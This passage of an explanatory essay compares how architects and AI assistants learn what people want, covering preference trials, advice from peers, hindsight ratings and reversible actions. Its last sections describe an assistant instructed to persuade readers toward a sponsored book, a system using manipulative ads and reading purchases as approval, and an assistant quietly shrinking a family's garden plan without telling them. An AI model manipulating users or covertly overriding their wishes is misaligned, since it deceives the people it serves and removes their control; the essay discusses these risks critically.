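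An employer who relied on either the original wishes or the average satisfaction score would have had everybody work from home. Letting people choose again worked better for the company too, more than doubling the gain in performance. The trial may not explain every change of mind, since some volunteers had stayed in the office and people's circumstances can change in nine months.

An assistant can use a draft as a prototype, and producing one takes almost no effort. The person who wanted only .com and co.uk addresses discovered the exception by looking at an example. People also reveal a lot when they correct a draft. *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes that users' corrections on average move a reply towards something they would like better, while allowing that a model may misunderstand the correction or that the user's goal may have changed. But users can only correct what they can see in the draft.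 A user can see that a message to a former wife is too long, but can't tell from the draft how she will take it.

### Asking people who already live with it

People who cannot try an option can ask someone who has it. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) describes an experiment in which 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time, some saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his height and favourite film, while others saw only another woman's rating of a date with him. The women who saw the rating predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by their peers, had the same result. Participants nevertheless believed that information about the event itself would be more useful.

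These were short experiences, and the advice came from fellow students, who may have had similar tastes. Families differ more in what they want from a garden. In the garden example, the starting estimate of 50 came from other people's reports. Surveying more families would make the average more precise, but the deviation of 10 would remain because it reflects how much families differ. The architect can reduce it by asking families who resemble this one, such as those who also moved from a flat and have never gardened. People who hated their garden and sold the house also need to be in the sample.

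Help can also improve people's imagination. Walsh and Ayton (2009) report that they reduced people's errors in predicting life with a health problem by using exercises that drew attention to how people adapt. An architect might combine the two approaches by giving the family another household's report from its third year and asking what they themselves would have got used to by then.

### Asking later, and leaving room to undo

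Hindsight ratings correct some of the errors in immediate ones, but developers can collect far fewer of them. A small random sample can still be enough to correct the average immediate rating. Suppose 10,000 conversations have an average immediate rating of 8.0, and the developer asks 200 randomly chosen users to rate theirs again after a month. Their ratings drop by 1.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The average drop is accurate to within about 0.3 points, so the developer can estimate that all 10,000 conversations would average about 6.8 in hindsight.

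The developer could do this separately for each kind of request. If ratings for recipes don't drop but ratings for relationship advice drop by 3 points, immediate ratings are good enough for recipes. The correction would be wrong if disappointed users were less likely to reply, and it wouldn't remove any bias that lasts longer than a month.

Where doubt remains, the assistant can choose an action that people can undo, such as saving the message to the former wife as a draft instead of sending it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a way to make their robot stay where it was when it was very unsure what its designer wanted, though another cautious rule worked better in their tests. Doing nothing isn't always safe, since the tenant in the damp flat will go on breathing mould while her assistant waits for certainty. And if Gilbert and Ebert are right that people like reversible choices less,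 it makes sense to keep a decision open only while there is still something to learn.

### Where the comparison with buildings breaks down

A family commissions one house and waits a year or more to see it, so months of questions are worth the trouble. An assistant can write an email in seconds, and showing the user a bad draft is often less trouble than asking questions first. The comparison with buildings works better when an assistant does something hard to undo, such as signing a lease or deleting files.

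People who share a building also have to compromise. A ward can't have its bathrooms on both sides of the room, so the design has to favor either the patients' view or the nurses'. An assistant can write briefly for one user and at length for another. But its model usually learns from everybody's ratings, so a preference shared by most raters can still shape the replies everyone else gets.

Researchers who evaluate a building can measure its temperature and talk to people who dislike it. A developer usually sees only the conversation, and perhaps shouldn't look further into the user's life.

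The most important difference is that an assistant can change a user's wish while asking about it. Architects do this too when they show clients a handsome photograph, but they rarely have thousands of chances to learn which photograph persuades people. Li and colleagues looked for such an effect and found none. People whom GPT-4 had interviewed judged the test cases much as others did. But the study had only 20 to 30 people for each method and task, so it could have missed a small shift, and GPT-4 was not instructed to persuade anyone. Salvi and colleagues' assistant was instructed to persuade readers, and it nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored book.

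Armstrong and Mindermann warn of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they love the product. One precaution is to record what someone wants before making any suggestions, so that the stated wish and the later report of satisfaction share fewer errors. An architect can do this by asking a family to describe an ideal Sunday at home before showing them a portfolio.

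They also point out that a system trying to serve an irrational person's preferences would have a reason to take control away from that person. An assistant that has learned to subtract 15 points from every wish for a garden could do this on a small scale by reducing the garden in its plan without telling the family. If it explains the correction instead, the family can reply that the grandmother has kept an allotment for forty years, in which case the correction probably doesn't apply to them.
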